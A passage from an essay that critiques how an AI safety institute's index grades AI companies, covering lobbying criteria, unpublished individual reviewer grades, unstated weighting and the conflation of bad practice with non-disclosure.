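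The grading scale for information sharing favours companies that share the institute's politics more broadly. To get an A, a company has to advocate stronger safety standards in public and to legislators, and undermining safety regulation is one of the criteria for an F. Lobbying can show whether a company's excuses are sincere, but a company might oppose a badly drafted bill and still test its models thoroughly. If lobbying had a separate grade, readers who disagree with the institute about regulation could ignore that grade.

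### What would let a reader check a grade?

Readers can check most of the evidence in the index but not how reviewers turned it into grades. The institute publishes only average grades, so a C could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F. Keeping individual grades confidential may help reviewers to be frank about powerful companies, but the institute could publish the grades without names.

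The lack of fixed weights makes the grades harder to interpret. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from a C+ to a B- between the two editions, although the company had dropped its promise to pause in that time and one reviewer thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The other reviewers may have valued its new risk reports more than the promise, or the change of reviewers may have raised the average, but outsiders can't tell which. Fixed weights would not necessarily be better, since someone would have to choose them, but reviewers could state the weights they used. An entry might read: "Reviewer 3, Anthropic, safety frameworks: B-. Governance counted for half. Without the retreat on pausing, this would have been a B+." A reader who thought the retreat deserved a bigger penalty would then know what to dispute. Stelling and colleagues' study of safety frameworks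 already comes close to this.

The grades also don't distinguish a bad practice from an undisclosed one. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' official reports and has to assume they are truthful. It can't assess how well a company protects its model weights, because companies rarely disclose this. DeepSeek got an F for risk assessment, and its entries for tests on biological and cyber risks are marked only "Not Mentioned". That supports a complaint about secrecy but doesn't show that DeepSeek ran no such tests. With a separate mark for missing evidence, readers could see which complaint they could make.

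Someone could also use the published evidence to test the panel's influence directly, by giving the same grading sheets to seven experts who oppose a ban on superintelligence and comparing their grades with the institute's.
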